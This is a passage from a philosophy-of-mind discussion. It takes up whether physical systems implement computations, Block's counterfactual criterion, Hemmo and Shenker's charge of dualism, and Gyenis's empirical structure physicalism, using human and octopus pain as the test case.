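A formal concept does not determine which physical systems embody it. General relativity describes where the planets are at each time. Suppose Jupiter stands for 0 when it is on one side of the sun and for 1 when it is on the other. The theory gives the positions but not the code, and if we may choose any code, a great many planetary systems will count as computers, as the bucket of water did. Block's remedy was to consider also how a system would respond to inputs it never received. If physicists can state that requirement for both machines in one theory,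 Hemmo and Shenker will again call the result type identity.

If no theory covers both machines, their common pattern can be stated only in mathematics, but that need not lead to dualism either. A dozen eggs and a dozen planets are equal in number, and we don't conclude that each egg has a non-physical ingredient. However, this reply depends on a gap between theories, which Wallace disputes, and it does not apply to humans and octopuses, which fall under the same physics.

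Gyenis would probably decline the question, since he doubts that theories of physics settle what exists. He concludes "so much worse for the *metaphysical* project, at least currently", though he imagines philosophers of mind taking this as bad news for a physicalism that relies on those theories to do so. Empirical structure physicalism concerns which regions the sciences can tell apart, and its defenders need not explain why several physical groups make up one kind.

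This position is consistent, but it undermines the argument from unlike computers. Gyenis's conclusion that the two machines are different kinds of physical thing assumes that we "insist on the metaphysical project", which he advises against. The argument from unions is unaffected, because it concerns only how psychology and physics classify regions.

Declining the question also leaves Hemmo and Shenker's charge of dualism unanswered. Empirical structure physicalism could be true even if human and octopus pain shared a non-physical ingredient, as long as physics distinguishes the regions with the ingredient from those without it. Gyenis's contrastive razor would not help, because a dualist can say that the ingredient is pain itself, whose presence psychologists do assert and can detect.
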